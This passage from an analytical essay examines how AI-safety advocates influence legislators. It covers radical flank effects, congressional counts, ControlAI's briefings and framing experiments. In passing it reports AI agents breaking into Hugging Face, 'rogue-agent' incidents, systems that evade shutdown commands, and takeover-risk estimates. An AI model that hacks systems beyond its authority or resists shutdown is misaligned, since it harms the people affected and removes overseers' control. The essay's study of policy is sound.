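Extreme demands are supposed to make milder ones look reasonable, as when one group wants to ban a technology and another only wants to inspect it. Sociologists call the influence of a movement's radicals on its moderates the radical flank effect, and it can help or harm the moderates.

Herbert Haines, who did much to establish the concept of radical flank effects, published a study of the American civil rights movement's finances in 1984. As Black militancy grew in the 1960s, outside donors gave more to moderate organisations such as the National Urban League. Haines concluded that the militants had made the moderates more attractive to donors. However, his evidence concerns only money, and donors had other reasons to give in those years.

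Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the contrast more directly in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). In two online experiments, they told 2,772 participants about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement and varied how radical another faction was. The moderates gained support when the other faction used radical tactics, such as destroying property, because the contrast made them seem less radical. A radical agenda did not have this effect.

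This is awkward for AI advocates, who mostly pursue extreme demands through conventional tactics. Senator Sanders is seeking a ban on superintelligence, or AI that surpasses humans, through a bill. Irreplaceable, a new group that wants to halt all frontier AI development, has a seven-figure campaign modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, according to AP.

Radical tactics can also harm the cause. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow estimated that violence by Black protesters in the 1960s pushed white voters towards the Republicans, probably by enough to give Richard Nixon the 1968 election. Nonviolent protest moved them towards the Democrats. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock compared mass nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, and found no general benefit from having an armed group fight for the same goal. The armed groups may have done indirect harm, because fewer people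 joined campaigns that had an armed group alongside them. These studies are limited evidence about a Senate bill, but they show that people may blame a whole movement for its radicals instead of viewing its moderates more favorably by comparison.

The timing of Sanders's proposed ban might suggest a flank effect, but it doesn't show that any member of Congress supported a milder bill because he had asked for more. He announced the ban on 3 September 2026, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. Within two weeks many members were promoting milder measures. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* described Democrats as split between the ban and narrower steps, such as tougher safety reviews. However, the House's kill-switch bill dated from July,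 and Coxon's warning, published five days after Sanders's announcement, could also have prompted members to act.

### Counting members of Congress

In July 2026 Segerie wrote that 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023, and that the number was doubling about every five and a half months. In a later comment he gave the figure as 39 (18 Republicans and 21 Democrats). He took the count from what he calls the AIPN tracker. AIPN probably stands for the AI Policy Network, which lobbies the federal government on AGI, according to Legis1. If so, the count may still be accurate, but it comes from an organisation with an interest in showing that concern is growing.

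The growth rate cannot be right for the whole period. If five members in early 2023 had doubled every five and a half months, there would be more than 700 by mid-2026, and Congress has only 535. Growing from five to 40 over about 40 months takes three doublings, or one about every 13 months. The faster rate might describe a shorter, more recent period.

An earlier count, *What Washington Says About AGI* (Roe, January 2026), used one AI model to research every member's public statements and another to score them. It listed 21 members who took AGI seriously, about a third of whom were worried mainly about losing a race to China. Such a count can therefore include members who believe that AGI is coming but may well want American companies to go faster.

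A House hearing in June 2025 would count as public discussion of AGI. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* and warned of China's "all-out push to dominate AGI" (U.S. Congress, 2025). Representative Dusty Johnson said he suspected that the day's testimony had "scared the hell out of" many committee members, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*.

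The most recent count, *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, November 2026), found that 42 senators and 120 House members in the incoming Congress had made statements taking catastrophic risk from AI seriously. That is 30 per cent of Congress, compared with 7 per cent in Segerie's essay and 4 per cent in Roe's count. Anthropic's model Claude did the first grading, and Amram then checked nearly all the senators but was less thorough with the House. The three counts use different criteria, so they do not form a trend. But a good part of the latest increase is probably real, because it is so large and because members said so much in September.

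### Posts, polls and a proposed ban

Coxon's resignation post, which accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", got more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 got 6.1 million. Leike's complaint that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" is a much milder charge than Coxon's, though Lichtenberg calls the two posts nearly identical. One account can produce many views, and some of the people who saw Coxon's post presumably thought he was wrong, so Lichtenberg shouldn't treat each view as an account that agreed with Coxon.

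AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, in which 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", is better evidence about the public. But it is only one poll, taken in the month of the alarm, and people who gave that answer may want a ban, an audit or just fewer data centres. It also doesn't show how much people care. Elmore says that Americans now rank the danger of AI above abortion and guns, while Segerie points out that only about 1 per cent of people named AI when Gallup asked for the country's most important problem. Pollsters get very different results when they give people a list of problems to choose from.

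Overton was describing policies, and Sanders's proposal is the only one of these indicators that concerns one. According to Common Dreams, it would also cover systems that can evade shutdown commands. But Sanders's support is weak evidence of what a politician can safely support, because Vermont has re-elected him for decades while he has held positions well to the left of his colleagues. A senator in a marginal seat who supported the ban and won would be much stronger evidence.

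### Candour or moderation

Nate Soares, co-author of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks his fellow advocates are too timid. Many of them fear that superintelligence will kill everyone, but talk to officials about AI-assisted bioweapons because that sounds more respectable. Soares thinks this wastes the meeting, leaves the official confused about the real problem, and makes the advocate seem evasive. He also suspects that people misread their failures. An advocate who seems embarrassed to bring up extinction will probably get an awkward response and blame the subject.

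Soares relies largely on his own meetings with officials and their staff since 2023. He found them more receptive than his colleagues had expected. On the book's website, *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?* collects similar statements from politicians. One politician refuses to vote for "the development of skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. The vote was on whether to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, so the speaker was defending federalism as well as opposing dangerous AI.

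Elmore makes a similar case from her experience as an organiser. When she started, AI safety experts in Berkeley told her that a pause was nearly impossible and that extinction was too "weird" for a mass movement. About three years later Mitt Romney, a former Republican presidential candidate, called the risk of extinction "our highest and most urgent national priority." Elmore compares this with same-sex marriage, which many people now believe they always supported. She argues that people remember being slightly ahead of their time and so forget how far the Overton window has moved. If she is right, though, people's memories of what was once unthinkable are weak evidence, including her own. Romney is also an imperfect example, since he had already written a bill on AI safety in 2024.

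In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Gabriel Alfour (2026) says that people were wrong to advise his group, ControlAI, to stick to "current issues". He cites the British lawmakers who have since backed its campaign.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems, doubts that bluntness is good general advice. He and Soares disagree about SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. Soares would have aimed it openly at the danger of extinction, and thinks the actual bill implied that annual safety reports could more or less deal with the problem. Shlegeris replies that a more restrictive bill would have been easier to attack, and he cannot see which opponents would have changed sides. They partly judge the bill by different standards. Soares doesn't insist that his version would have been more likely to pass, and cares more about its effect on the debate,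 while Shlegeris thinks the actual bill would have reduced the risk if it had become law.

Candid advocates also won't all have the same message. One who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent may think that a badly designed halt would make things worse, and would then have to say something more complicated than "stop" to be honest.

Segerie mostly favours candour, but he sees some reasons for restraint. About ten organisations once invited CeSIA to sign a joint submission to an international consultation. Most of them had publicly called for red lines on AI, yet the text named no specific risk, because the drafters feared that officials would stop reading at the first one they disagreed with. Segerie hesitated for two weeks and then refused to sign. He accepts that it can make sense to be less blunt at a first meeting, and that international institutions are less willing to admit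 groups they see as pure advocates. He therefore thinks different groups should do different jobs. *The invisible side of AI governance* similarly describes quiet work inside ministries as a complement to public campaigning.

Segerie's evidence of self-censorship was weaker than he first thought. He searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation and found the word "takeover" in just one. A reader then used Claude to search for the idea instead of the word, and found 108 submissions that mentioned loss of control or something like it. Segerie agreed that his search had been too narrow, but when he reread some of the submissions, he counted only about nine that mentioned extinction or human disempowerment. Organisations seem to have been fairly willing to say that AI might escape human control, but much less willing to describe the possible consequences.

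### What moved the window

Shlegeris and Soares also disagree about why the Overton window in Washington has moved. Shlegeris thinks it moved almost entirely because AI has become more capable. Soares says officials were already receptive in 2023, and that advocates who showed them experiments and explained the danger are a big part of why it moved.

The indicators can't settle this, because models, incidents and advocacy all increased together. Some comparisons help rule out simple explanations. In YouGov polls that Segerie cites, the share of Americans who expected AI to harm society rose from 34 per cent in December 2024 to 47 per cent in June 2025. The hacks of summer 2026 came too late to have caused that rise. Better models alone can't explain the reach of Coxon's post either. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic with a warning that "the world is in peril", and his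 post got roughly a million views in two days. Sharma seems to have reached fewer people than Leike did in May 2024, even though models had become far more capable by then.

The incidents did not move Congress immediately either. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July. On 4 September, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reported that politicians were still focused on other matters. A week later, after Coxon's post, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) described nearly the opposite. This change is the best evidence that a messenger mattered. However, the Senate was in recess at the time, and in the days just before Coxon's post, news broke of another rogue-agent incident and OpenAI released a more powerful model.

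Reporters also gave different explanations for Congress's interest in AI. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse (2026) links it to the cyberattacks. Hindustan Times quotes a policy adviser who thought most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time, although Bengio and Russell had testified to a Senate subcommittee three years earlier.

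Lichtenberg suggests two further causes. Americans had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, so Coxon had an audience that already disliked the industry. His post may also have spread through what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, and repeat it to others, who then hear it more often too. True and false warnings can both spread this way, so the size of Coxon's audience is little evidence of whether he was right.

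Advocates probably contributed. They had spent years making the idea of losing control of AI familiar, which may be why so many people understood Coxon at once. But the indicators would look much the same if the hacks and the new models had caused nearly all of the change. To tell the difference, researchers would need to know which legislators the advocates had briefed, and when, and compare them with similar colleagues who saw the same news but were not briefed.

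## What outreach does to legislators

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports an experiment comparing legislators who had received different messages about AI. It tested whether a story or expert information is better at getting a legislator's attention. The messages were emails, not briefings.

### Emails to 7,300 offices

In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, Daniel Schiff (who also counted the frames in federal AI documents) and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. They wrote six versions of the email and assigned them at random. Some offices got a narrative, such as the growing rivalry between the US and China, or the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others got neutral facts and a fact sheet. A control group got background on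 the think tank and a link to its website. Each type of email had two versions, one framing AI as a matter of technological competition and the other as an ethical issue. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar that December.

Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by link clicks, webinar registration and webinar attendance. Compared with the control group, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and narratives by 34 per cent. The researchers treat the two as equally effective, which surprised them because people who work on AI policy put so much weight on technical expertise.

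Both percentages are relative to the control group's rate of engagement. How many more responses an advocate should expect depends heavily on that rate, which neither the paper's abstract nor Schiff and Schiff's article for a London School of Economics blog gives. Suppose that each of the three kinds of content went to about 2,400 offices. A 34 per cent increase would then mean about 40 more offices responding if the control group's rate were 5 per cent, and about 165 more if it were 20 per cent.

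Legislators engaged as much with emails that used the ethical frame as with those that used the competitive one, whatever their party. Schiff and Schiff conclude that different frames were "still in play". If they are right, nobody had fixed the terms of the debate for state legislators by the end of 2021. Alternatively, a frame may have little effect on whether someone clicks on a link but a considerable effect on what they think after reading.

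Clicking a link doesn't show that a legislator changed their mind. A legislator may open a fact sheet to prepare an argument against it, or an aide may open it and never mention it. Schiff and Schiff did not ask legislators for their views before and after, or track their votes. The control group's link was also duller, a think tank's home page rather than the story of a wrongful arrest, so part of the increase may reflect curiosity about the link. Because the assignment was random, a researcher could still check which of these offices went on to sponsor AI bills, but the effect of one email would probably be too small to detect among everything else that has happened since.

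Two further results bear on the first-mover argument. Legislators in states that had not yet legislated on AI were more likely to engage, as one would expect if attention is easier to get while an issue is unsettled. Legislators in well-staffed, full-time legislatures also engaged more, so the emails worked least well where legislators probably had the fewest other sources of information. Schiff and Schiff randomised the emails, but they could not randomise which states had AI laws, and states without them may differ from the others in many ways. No rival sender followed with a different message, so the experiment cannot show whether the first sender kept any advantage.

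### Whom members of Congress followed

Legislators also hear from people who don't contact them directly. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) examined whether members of Congress took up the public's frames for AI. He collected 4.9 million Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI from 2017 to 2019, the 1,477 messages about AI that members of Congress posted in the same years, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned artificial intelligence. He used keyword lists to find three frames, which he called innovation, ethics and competition, and a message could contain more than one.

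Innovation was the most common frame overall, but the framing in Congress changed quickly. The ethics frame rose from almost none of Congress's AI messages to about half, overtaking innovation, and the competition frame rose from almost none to about a quarter. In the public's messages, the ethics frame grew only from 5 or 6 per cent to 8 per cent.

To look for influence, Schiff first compared the number of public messages in a week with the number from Congress in the same week. Two series that are both rising will seem related even if neither affects the other, so he used a statistical model (ARIMA) that accounts for trends and for similarity between consecutive weeks. The table shows how many more messages Congress posted in weeks when public messages were one standard deviation higher.

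| Subject of the messages | Congress's weekly average | Additional messages | Increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

In the other direction, a similar rise in Congress's messages was associated with only 2.4 per cent more messages from the public. Schiff also ran a vector autoregression model, which predicts each group's messages from what all three groups posted in the previous two weeks. It showed much the same pattern, and the public accounted for 9 or 10 per cent of the variation in Congress's attention to AI.

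Schiff concludes that the public leads Congress on AI in general and on innovation, but has no special influence on ethics. The evidence for the first claim is stronger than for the second. The estimate for ethics is smaller and less certain than for innovation, but the two are close enough that the real effects could be the same. The estimate for competition is much nearer to zero, perhaps because members take their views on China from military and economic specialists.

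Schiff warns against reading the results as proof of causation. A new product or a scandal could have prompted both groups to post. An earlier study of 100 policy topics, by Pablo Barberá and colleagues, found that the general public did not lead Congress. People who use the hashtag #AI are also an unrepresentative sample of the public. Many of them presumably work in technology or sell it, so some of the apparent public influence on innovation may come from the industry.

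The rise of the ethics frame is perhaps the most encouraging result for advocates. Members of Congress greatly increased their attention to ethics while the public barely did, so they probably didn't get the idea from the public. They may have got it from the *New York Times*, whose coverage of AI ethics was also growing, or from academics and campaigners who briefed congressional offices, though private briefings wouldn't appear in a collection of tweets.

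### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI's main method is private meetings. Its founders' plan, the Direct Institutional Plan, is to draft policies that would prevent superintelligence, then explain the danger to every relevant person in the democratic process and ask each of them to take a public position. Alfour, who originated the plan, thinks most officials have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction, so an advocate needs to get a politician's attention, usually with a cold email, and then supply the information. He thinks most policy groups misunderstand this and act as if they had to persuade officials, which makes them worry about seeming respectable.

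*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, gives the fullest account of the British campaign, which began in December 2024. About three full-time employees asked politicians for meetings, explained the risk, and invited them to sign a short statement. By 5 May 2026 they had held more than 160 meetings and had 125 signatures, 93 from the Westminster Parliament and 32 from the devolved legislatures.

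These figures come from the campaign, and lgonza and their coauthor are not independent of it. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They disclose these ties and invite criticism.

lgonza puts ControlAI's conversion rate at 48.5 per cent among politicians who had a meeting and did not already support the cause. This is lower than Alfour's figures from February 2026 might suggest. He wrote that ControlAI had briefed more than 150 lawmakers and that 112, about three-quarters, supported its campaign. At lgonza's rate, 160 meetings would produce at most 78 signatures, so many of the 125 must have come in some other way. Some politicians signed by email or before their meeting began. Supporters of the campaign had also sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with 5 to 10 signatures.

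Even so, persuading about half of the politicians one meets is impressive if supporting the statement commits them to a lot. The statement has three parts. The first reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company executives have called the risk of extinction a global priority. The second says that specialised AI is beneficial but that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security." The third calls on the government to deliver the binding regulation it promised for the most powerful systems.

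lgonza rates this as a demanding request, and the second part certainly goes further than most politicians had gone in 2024. But the first part only says what other people have said, so someone could sign it without expecting anyone to die. The third repeats a promise from Labour's 2024 manifesto, which is not a daring thing for a Labour MP to support. A signature is therefore better evidence that a politician takes the subject seriously than that he accepts Alfour's view of it.

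The signatures also had some consequences. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. In March Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill. The group helped draft the amendment, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. It would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to be shut down in an emergency, and would require a report on the causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. The Commons had not considered the amendment by early May. lgonza adds that in Canada one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and that several parliamentary hearings followed.

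Alfour was right that politicians would listen. His stronger claim, that information is what politicians lack, fits the evidence less well. About half of those briefed did not sign, although they heard the same information as those who did. They may have needed persuading, more time, or permission from their party.

### What to compare the briefings with

lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and finds its recruitment among the fastest, at about 94 parliamentarians a year. The nearest in speed was the People's Pledge of 2011, which signed up 87 MPs for a referendum on membership of the European Union in about a year. The People's Pledge had well-connected founders and an issue that voters already cared about, whereas ControlAI started without a single parliamentary contact.

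The comparison is less favourable when it is limited to the same kind of politician. ControlAI's 93 signatories at Westminster were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so it signed up about 46 MPs in sixteen months. Other campaigns on the list are hard to compare because one collected pledges from local councillors and another from voters. All eight were also well known and fairly successful, so they are little help in estimating how often this sort of campaign fails.

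Comparing ControlAI with other campaigns can show only whether it recruits politicians quickly, not whether its briefings changed anyone's mind. Politicians who accept a meeting about human extinction from a group they have never heard of are probably more worried, or more curious, than those who ignore the email. Some would have spoken up anyway as AI systems improved. ControlAI also was not the first to raise the subject in Britain, where the government had hosted an international summit on AI safety a year before the campaign began.

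The political scientist Adam Zelizer addressed this problem with a randomized experiment. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he describes working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature, where he briefed about 75 legislators on real bills. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and picked four at random for each legislator, so on average about 19 legislators were briefed on any given bill. If the briefed legislators support a bill more often, their prior interest cannot be the explanation, because chance decided who was briefed.

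ControlAI could do something similar, because three people cannot approach a whole parliament at once. They could put a list of politicians in random order and invite the first half this year and the second half next year. At the end of the first year, a researcher would compare everyone in the first half, including those who refused a meeting, with everyone in the second. The comparison could use speeches, parliamentary questions and votes, but not signatures on the statement, since mainly the invited politicians would have had a chance to sign it. Politicians talk to each other, so some of the effect would spread to the second half, and the comparison would understate the briefings' effect. Following both groups for longer would help to show whether any change of opinion lasted.

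### Segerie's four levels

A signature also does not show how much a politician will do. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie proposes a scale for this in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. At Level 0, a policymaker knows that serious people think there is a big problem. At Level 1 he is convinced that AI threatens human survival, at Level 2 he actively works to reduce the danger, and at Level 3 he does so even when it is to his own disadvantage or he has no allies. Segerie defines political will as progress through these levels by the people who make, enforce and explain policy. He thinks at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums have not reached Level 0. He counts roughly three members of Congress at Level 3.

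Segerie's case for outreach is that governments and companies are not using the safety measures that researchers have already worked out, so another paper will usually achieve less than another meeting. He cites a 2025 estimate by Green-Lowe of CAIP, an AI policy group in Washington, that American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He also cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 per cent if the world carries on much as it does now, and 7 per cent under a strong international agreement. Greenblatt later thought the agreement would reduce the risk by less, and Segerie changed the second figure to 19 per cent. These are one researcher's guesses, but Segerie's argument depends only on the agreement lowering the risk, not on the exact figures.

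One reader of the essay, himself an advocate, thought the four levels were too uneven to measure and suggested eight, which separate private concern from public statements. Segerie agreed. The change would help with a case like ControlAI's, where a politician's signature on a statement, or the lack of one, may not show whether they are convinced.

Another reader doubted that current best practices would be enough for much more capable systems, and a third worried that advocates might win rules built around tests that later systems make useless. Segerie replied that he never claimed the measures were sufficient. He argued that incident reports and outside evaluations would at least reveal when the measures were failing, and that companies are unlikely to provide either without a legal duty. This answers the first objection well but the second less well, because a law can keep requiring a test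 that is no longer informative.

The contrast between research and outreach is also too sharp. Segerie says that his organisation used a paper on "agentic misalignment" in most of its presentations to policymakers. Without such experiments, its staff would have less to show an official. Research on audiences may matter too. A reader with a background in corporate lobbying described a Social Change Lab trial of about 3,500 people, in which reading about AI-enabled warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. The participants were not legislators, but an advocate meeting a minister for half an hour would want to know whether legislators respond the same way.

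That reader also thought it would be very hard to change policymakers' beliefs if neither donors nor voters wanted what the advocates were asking for. Segerie treats private persuasion and public pressure as mostly separate. He says his organisation helped bring about a French video on superintelligence that had five million views, but that the organisation's policy successes came from face-to-face conversations. But officials may have agreed to some of those conversations because the subject was already in the news.

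Segerie dismisses too quickly the objection that advocacy might backfire by making AI a partisan issue or locking in a bad rule. He answers that AI policy is already partisan and the rules are already flawed, but the partisanship and the rules could both get worse. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) describes early American policymaking on AI as apparently bipartisan, so there was some bipartisanship to lose.

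The biggest difficulty is getting legislators to act on what they believe. Many members of Congress heard the warning about catastrophic risk in September 2026 and still passed nothing before the election. More of them had reached Level 0 or Level 1, and perhaps Level 2, but they still lacked time and a willing president. This counts against Segerie's view that policymakers do nothing mainly because they have never had a serious conversation about the risk.

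### Seven meetings to one

Advocates also have to compete for officials' time. Segerie writes that in 2023 the industry secured seven times as many meetings on AI with the European Commission as civil society. The figure comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. It counted 97 meetings between senior Commission officials and outside interests. Industry had 84 of them, including ten for Google, while civil society had 12 and academics had one.

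The arithmetic is right, but the claim covers only senior officials in one institution in one year. It leaves out the European Parliament and the member states, which were negotiating the AI Act at the time. The meeting count doesn't show who asked for the meetings or what the participants discussed. Many companies expected the law to affect them, and they did not all want the same thing.

The imbalance is similar in Britain. lgonza counts more than 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry from late 2024 to late 2025. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1 across 350 meetings. ControlAI briefed the prime minister's office, but most of its 125 signatories were ordinary members of the two houses and the devolved legislatures. Ministers decide whether the government will introduce a bill, so the industry's meetings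 with them represent a different kind of access from ControlAI's signatures.

None of these counts show that the industry arrived first. The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021, so the 2023 meetings took place two years after officials had chosen the basic design. The companies presumably kept going because the text was still changing and being first was not all that mattered. A lobbyist who sees an official every month can respond to each new draft, which an advocate who gave one excellent briefing in 2020 cannot do.

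But frequent access did not give the industry everything it wanted. The final Act imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models. The original proposal had no such duties, and several large companies had opposed them. Officials may also discount what they hear from someone with an obvious interest, however often they hear it.

Segerie's experience suggests that advocates overrate being first. Senior colleagues often told him an institution was "already covered", and he then found that one person had given one talk there in 2023. He also says his organisation was the first to present on loss of control at three major international institutions, which he doesn't name publicly. If he is right that officials need to hear a message several times from independent sources, those first presentations will achieve little unless other people present there too.

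The advantages of reaching legislators first and of briefing them often are hard to separate in practice, because an adviser who arrives early and proves useful gets invited back. To separate them, a researcher would have to randomize both the order and the number of briefings, so that some legislators heard from one side first but from the other side more often. Neither the email experiment nor ControlAI's campaign did this. Until someone does, the meeting counts give advocates more reason to keep going back than to hurry to be first.

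## Whether the first frame lasts in people's minds

Political scientists have tested how the order and repetition of messages affect citizens' opinions, using news articles rather than briefings. In some experiments people ended up favoring the side they read last, and in others the side they read first. The outcome seems to depend on how people form an opinion and on what they read between messages.

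### Two ways of forming an opinion

In a well-known framing experiment of the 1990s, researchers asked participants whether they would let a hate group hold a public rally. Those who had just read an editorial about free speech were more tolerant than those who had read one about public safety. Most people care about both, and the editorial affected which one they gave more weight. When people read the best arguments for both sides together, the framing effects tend to cancel out.

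The outcome is harder to predict when the two sides speak weeks apart, because people forget. In 1986 the psychologists Reid Hastie and Bernadette Park distinguished judgements made "on-line" from judgements made from memory. Someone who judges on-line keeps a running view and adjusts it as new information arrives. She may forget the information within days, but she remembers the view. Someone who judges from memory forms a view only when he needs one, from whatever he can recall.

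Suppose two congressional aides hear the same briefing on the dangers of advanced AI. One decides then and there that the danger is serious, while the other takes notes without forming an opinion. Three weeks later both meet a lobbyist who says that safety rules would ruin small companies. The first aide compares this argument with the opinion she already has, and may well find it weak. The second aide will mostly remember the lobbyist's argument if the senator asks for his view the next morning.

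These are extreme cases, and most people probably do some of both, but the distinction matters for the first-mover argument. If policymakers keep a running judgement, an early advocate can influence it before anyone else does, but if they rebuild their opinions from memory, approaching them early mainly gives opponents time to make their case last.

### When the latest message wins

*Dynamic Public Opinion* (Dennis Chong and James Druckman, 2010) reports two experiments on this question, one about the Patriot Act and one about a proposal to limit urban growth. Participants read an argument for one side and then, days or weeks later, usually an argument for the other. In the urban growth experiment, some people first read that limits would preserve open space and later that they would make housing more expensive.

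Most people followed the latest message. Those who read about open space and then about housing costs ended up opposing the limits, although they had read one good argument on each side. If they had read both arguments on the same day, the effects would probably have cancelled out. Chong and Druckman's explanation is that earlier arguments become harder to recall over time, so people give more weight to the recent one.

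The exceptions to this pattern fit Hastie and Park's distinction. In the Patriot Act experiment, Chong and Druckman asked some participants to rate how far each statement raised or lowered their support for the law, which pushed them to form an opinion as they read. They asked others to rate how dynamic the wording was, which gave them no reason to form one. The later message generally had little effect on people who formed strong opinions on first reading. The tendency to follow the latest message was also weaker for the Patriot Act than for urban growth, perhaps because more people already had a view of the law.

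If most people behave this way, making a case just before the vote works better than making it early. But Chong and Druckman's participants heard little about either subject between the two messages. Outside the experiment, people who become interested in an issue can read more about it, and an organisation can repeat its case.

### When the first message wins

Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012), in *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*, changed what happened in between. They recruited 547 people, both Northwestern University students and other adults from the area, for what they described as a study of news coverage. The study ran in four weekly sessions between November 2010 and February 2011, within a year after President Obama's health care law passed.

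To find two frames of similar strength, the researchers tested ten on a separate group of 54 people and chose one for each side. The supporting frame presented government health insurance as a remedy for inequality, and the opposing frame stressed its cost to taxpayers. The group had rated them almost equally effective, at 5.82 and 6.07 on a seven-point scale.

In the first session, some participants read two articles with the inequality frame and others read two with the cost frame. In the fourth session, three weeks later, they read two articles with the opposite frame. What they read in the second and third sessions depended on which of three conditions the researchers had randomly assigned them to:

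- Some read eight articles on unrelated subjects, such as 3-D films, as in the earlier experiments.
- Some read four more articles with the frame they had started with, plus four on unrelated subjects.
- Some had 15 minutes with a website of 35 articles and could read whatever they liked, or nothing. Four of the articles used the frame they had started with, and four used the opposite one.

The table gives average support for universal government health insurance on a seven-point scale. A control group that read nothing about health care scored 4.90 at the start and 4.95 at the end.

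| Reading in weeks one and two | Order of frames | After first frame | After opposite frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated subjects | Inequality, then cost | 5.43 | 4.47 |
| Unrelated subjects | Cost, then inequality | 3.75 | 5.35 |
| First frame repeated | Inequality, then cost | 5.63 | 5.40 |
| First frame repeated | Cost, then inequality | 3.50 | 3.82 |
| Free choice | Inequality, then cost | 5.56 | 5.19 |
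| Free choice | Cost, then inequality | 3.74 | 3.95 |

People who had read nothing relevant in the middle weeks changed sides, as in 2010. Those who started with the cost frame went from the strongest opponents of government insurance in their experimental condition to its strongest supporters. But the opposite frame barely moved people when the researchers had repeated the first one, and it had little effect on people who had chosen their own reading.

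Comparing people who began with opposite frames shows how much of the first frame's influence lasted. Among those who chose their own reading, the two groups were 1.82 points apart after the first session and 1.24 points apart at the end, so about two-thirds of the gap remained. Among those who saw the first frame repeated, about three-quarters of the gap remained.

The evidence that early frames last when people choose their own reading is weaker than these figures suggest, because it comes mainly from those who began with the cost frame. People who began with the inequality frame and then chose their reading finished at 5.19, not significantly above the control group's 4.95. Their fall from 5.56 was not significant either, so the data don't show whether the early frame lasted or mostly wore off.

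### What people did in between

Participants who chose their own reading tended to favour the frame they had read first. They opened about eight articles in each session, only about one of which used either health care frame. Those who had started with inequality read about one more article per session on inequality than on cost, and those who had started with cost favoured cost by a slightly smaller margin. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, the tendency to look for information that supports an existing opinion and to judge it more kindly.

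People who had read both frames in the first session split evenly between the two sides afterwards. This suggests that hearing the other side on the same day could protect a policymaker against a one-sided first briefing. It also suggests that someone who arrives first and is honest about the opposing arguments may give up much of the advantage of going first.

People also became more certain of their opinions during the middle weeks. Among those who started with inequality and then chose their reading, average certainty rose from 3.34 to 4.44, while among those who read about unrelated subjects it hardly changed. Certainty also rose among people who read both frames repeatedly, although their opinions did not change. Hearing more about a subject seems to make people more confident in their view of it, even when what they hear is balanced.

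Participants who had repeatedly read one side, or had chosen their own articles after a one-sided start, then rated the opposing articles as less effective than the control group rated the articles it read. They were also less inclined to give an email address for more information about health care. These reactions may be a bigger obstacle for a group arriving late than the opinions people already hold, because the group first has to get people to listen.

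Druckman and colleagues attribute the persistence of early frames partly to biased reading, but they have weaker evidence for this explanation than for the persistence itself. After they accounted for people's opinions after the first session, the choice of articles in the third session had only a small, marginally significant relationship with final opinions, and the choice in the second session had no independent relationship with them. Choosing an article may affect opinions more by making people think about the subject than through what the article says.

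The early frame also affected opinions on subjects the articles had not mentioned. Participants who read about inequality became more favourable to immigration and to higher taxes for public services, and those who read about cost mostly became less favourable. Opinions on both subjects then followed much the same course as those on health care. If opinions on AI behave the same way, a legislator who first hears about AI as a contest with China may carry that view over to immigration rules for engineers or to chip exports, though nobody appears to have tested this.

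### A worked example

An example with invented numbers helps to separate the effect of repetition from the effect of forgetting. Suppose two equally strong messages push opinion in opposite directions and arrive three weeks apart, and that a message loses half its influence every week.

When the second message arrives, the first has halved three times:

1 × ½ × ½ × ½ = 0.125

The second message has its full weight of 1, so it has eight times the influence of the first. Most of Chong and Druckman's participants changed their minds in roughly this situation.

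Now suppose that the first side repeats its message after one week and again after two. When the opposition finally speaks, the original message has a weight of 0.125, the first repetition has 0.25 and the second has 0.5:

0.125 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.875

The two sides' influence nearly cancels out, at 0.875 for the first side and 1 for the other. Most of the first side's influence comes from its latest repetition, and only a seventh comes from the original message. Starting early helps an advocate in this position mainly by leaving time to keep repeating the message.

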